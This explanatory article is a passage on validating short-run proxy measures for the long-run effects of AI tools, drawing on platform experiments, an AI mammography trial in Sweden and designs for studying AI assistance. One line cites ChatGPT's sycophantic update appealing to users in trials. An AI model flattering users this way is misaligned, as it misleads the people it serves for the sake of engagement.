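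Software teams already have sets of measures that could play this role. DORA, a research program now at Google, is best known for four: how often a team puts changes into use, how long a change takes to get there, what share of changes cause a failure, and how long the team takes to restore service. A team that used AI to push out careless changes would score well on the first two, but the other two would probably reveal the failures. In 2021, Nicole Forsgren and colleagues proposed SPACE, a broader framework named for the five areas it covers: satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. They advise teams to choose measures from at least three of these.

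Both are sensible ways to avoid relying on one number. But neither provides a way to weigh a 20% rise in activity against a 5% fall in satisfaction, whereas a surrogate index gets its weights from data on the outcome. All the measures in a varied set can also miss the same thing. For example, none of the four DORA measures would show that developers were losing the ability to work without AI.

### Why AI strains the method

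AI changes how people produce the short-run result, so surrogacy and comparability may both fail. For example, an index fitted to the older job proposals that Galdin and Silbert studied would have predicted better work from everyone who used ChatGPT to write a proposal.

Researchers could estimate how the short-run measure relates to the long-run outcome among people who already use AI. They would need a separate estimate for people who don't, because the same short-run score can predict different long-run outcomes in the two groups. People also choose whether to use AI, so the two estimates may differ for reasons unrelated to the tool.

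Another difficulty is that AI assistance usually continues, whereas GAIN helped people look for work for a limited time. Measures taken soon after a developer adopts an assistant can't capture the effects of using it in later months, such as a slow loss of skill.

The tool also changes while a company waits for the outcome. The long-run result still shows whether the early measure predicted the outcome for the old tool, but the company has to assume that the same relation holds for the new one.

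### What digital companies have learned

Websites and apps have the most experience with this problem, because the largest of them run at least 10,000 randomized experiments a year, most for only a few weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Their standard problem was to use seven days of clicks, likes and visits to predict how a change in ranking would affect the number of daily users six months later. The paper notes that companies may face a similar problem when they adjust a chatbot.

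The experts largely agreed that the early effect usually points in the right direction. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find one experiment in which a significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. The 95% figure is less reassuring if most changes fail. If 90% were not worth launching, someone who always said no would be right 90% of the time.

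An elaborate index was often no better than an "autosurrogate", the short-run version of the outcome itself, such as daily users in the first week. Managers also stop trusting an index if nobody can explain why it moved. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), by contrast, found that a surrogate index closely matched the measured effect on 18-month revenue, while choosing customers by their first few months' revenue had no detectable benefit.

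The size of an effect changes more often than its direction. A novelty effect is a response that fades as people get used to a change. At Pinterest, notification badges raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. Experts at some platforms thought novelty rarely affected decisions, while one platform discards the first few days of data. Novelty could matter a lot for AI tools. In the open-source projects that adopted Cursor, the surge in new code was gone after two months, which a four-week trial would not have shown. Effects can also grow as people learn. In an experiment at the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements were sometimes more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

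Sigerson and colleagues also list cases in which the direction did reverse.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time on the site | More time after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |
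| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining their searches | People came back less often |

In all four cases, counting early activity would have favored the lower-quality version. ChatGPT's sycophantic update similarly appealed to users in OpenAI's trials. So the finding that reversals are rare is least reassuring for changes that make a product more attractive without making it more useful.

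There are several ways to misjudge how a short-run measure relates to a long-run outcome. Past user data are likely to mislead because people with more free time are more active both now and later. A collection of experiments can also mislead, because chance may put a few more enthusiasts in one group, making it more active on both day 7 and day 60 even if the treatment has no effect. Across many experiments, this noise makes early and late effects look related. One remedy is to split each experiment's users randomly in half and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other.

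Goodhart's law applies to surrogates too. Even if activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team can raise the day-7 figure by sending users a notification every seven days, without giving them a reason to stay.

Sigerson and colleagues recommend that companies run at least a few long experiments, because nobody can validate a surrogate without them. They also recommend that a company with enough long experiments learn its surrogates from these instead of from ordinary user data. Few companies have enough, since an index needs at least as many experiments as it has components. The existing experiments are also a biased selection, because teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large, and especially if it is obviously bad.

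That selection also weakens the claim that reversals are rare, and systematic public evidence is scarce, according to the paper. The outcomes were also mostly business results. A surrogate that correctly predicts how many people will still use a chatbot in six months doesn't show whether they are better off.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows what it takes to measure a short-run outcome and then a long-run one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and highlighted suspicious areas.

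The first three rows of the table come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and the fourth from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 | 44% fewer |
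| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 | 29% more (9% to 51% more) |
| False alarms | — | — | 1% more (9% fewer to 11% more) |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 | 12% fewer (35% fewer to 18% more) |
| Deaths from breast cancer | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown |

The lighter workload shows only that the program saves radiologists' time. The program would have saved as much time if it had missed half of the cancers. The number of cancers found is closer to what patients care about, but some cancers would never have caused harm, and finding those (overdiagnosis) leads to needless treatment.

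Cancers found between screenings, called interval cancers, are better evidence because they include those that screening missed. They also tend to be aggressive and have a relatively poor prognosis, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. The researchers aimed to show that AI would not raise the number of interval cancers by 20% or more, and the upper limit of 18% just met that standard. The 12% reduction could be due to chance.

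Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% without AI to 80.5% with it. Most of this rise comes from the additional cancers found rather than from a reduction in missed cancers. Screening found 262 cancers without AI and 338 with it, and the rates imply about 93 and 82 interval cancers. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, the 76 additional cancers would still have raised sensitivity to 338 ÷ (338 + 93) = 78.4%.

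AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Unless this difference is due to chance, most of the additional cancers would not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may mean treating women who would never have become ill. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But we would expect many small cancers that haven't spread whether early detection was saving lives or leading to unnecessary treatment. Better evidence of benefit is that 21 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were not luminal A, a type that typically grows slowly, and about half of the additional non-invasive cancers were high-grade.

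Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, points out that none of the trial's analyses measured breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis. Detecting an effect on deaths would take a far larger trial. Suppose 3 women in 1,000 would die of breast cancer during the follow-up and AI reduced this by a tenth. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference would take about 500,000 women in each group. The published results also don't show whether these radiologists can still read mammograms as well without AI. The drop in unassisted detection among colonoscopists is some reason to check.

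The researchers had used version 1.7 of the program, but version 2.1 was in clinical use from December 2024, more than a year before the results on interval cancers (those that appear between screenings) were published. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both versions on 117,709 older Norwegian mammograms. The new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the old version. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5% with the new version and 45% with the old. Someone who looked only at the cancers found at screening would have expected the update to prevent more interval cancers.

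A new setting can also create problems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British hospitals tried Google's mammography program on current patients, the images differed enough from earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the program's threshold.

Quick measures have held up so far in the Swedish trial. The researchers kept following the women and found that the early gain in detection came without a rise in interval cancers. A model's accuracy alone would have been much weaker evidence. Sánchez describes a trial in which GPT-4 scored 92% on diagnostic cases by itself, but doctors who could use it scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of doctors who couldn't.

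### Study designs for AI assistance

Few studies of AI assistance can recruit 100,000 people, but a company or university can look beyond its quick measures in cheaper ways.

| Design | What it can reveal | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tool and test people | Whether they can do the task alone | Supervised time; annoyance at losing the tool may lower scores |
| Repeat the test weeks later | Whether they retained the skill and can apply it to new problems | Paying people to return; those who did badly may stay away |
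| Follow the work to its users | Whether anyone uses it, and what goes wrong | Months of tracking; serious failures are rare |
| Keep a random group without AI | The overall effect over months | Lost benefits; people may refuse or use AI secretly |
| Measure time and harm for others | Work that AI shifts to colleagues, customers or patients | Finding those affected and getting their cooperation |

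Testing people without the tool is the easiest way to learn about their skill, and the results are more informative if researchers can link them to usage records. Tracking how work holds up for its users is manageable with a random sample. A company could choose 100 merged changes at random, half of them written with AI, and check after six months which ones customers use and how many hours went into fixing them. This would show how the work turned out, but not whether AI was the reason, unless the changes had been randomly assigned to be written with or without AI.

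A randomized holdout gives better evidence of cause. Suppose a company gives an assistant to 900 of its 1,000 developers and withholds it from a random 100. If the assistant raises a developer's output by 5%, the holdout reduces the company's total output by 0.5%. With groups of this size, the smallest effect the company can reliably detect is about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 if it divided the developers equally. Assigning whole teams would prevent colleagues in the two groups from affecting each other's work, but would require more people. The holdout also measures the combined effect of all versions of the assistant released during the year, not the effect of any one version. Enthusiasts may also refuse to take part, a problem in METR's second trial.

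An AI tool's downsides for other people are easy to miss because its telemetry covers only its users. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of patients whose doctors take notes with AI. Adding up everyone's time can change the conclusion. If AI saves the writer of a report 30 minutes but makes the report longer, so that each of three readers needs 15 more minutes, the company loses 15 minutes overall.

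### When a quick proxy is good enough

Waiting for long-run outcomes also limits how many experiments a team can run. In 40 weeks, a team can run 20 two-week experiments one after another, or five eight-week ones. If the shorter experiments lead to the right decision 95% of the time, the team makes about 19 good decisions and one bad one, instead of five good ones. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes, under assumptions its researchers consider reasonable, that the faster cycle is worth the loss of reliability.

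This calculation works for small changes that the team can reverse. A quick proxy is also more trustworthy if it has predicted long-run effects for the same kind of change, if nobody gains by inflating it, and if any plausible unmeasured harm would be too small to change the decision. A company that wants to reduce the delay before code suggestions appear can probably rely on a two-week test. Relying on quick measures alone is riskier if one bad decision could do lasting damage, for example by leaving a year's recruits unable to check the code they are responsible for. In that case, a company can introduce the tool based on quick measures while keeping a small comparison group without it and testing some of the recruits without AI every few months.
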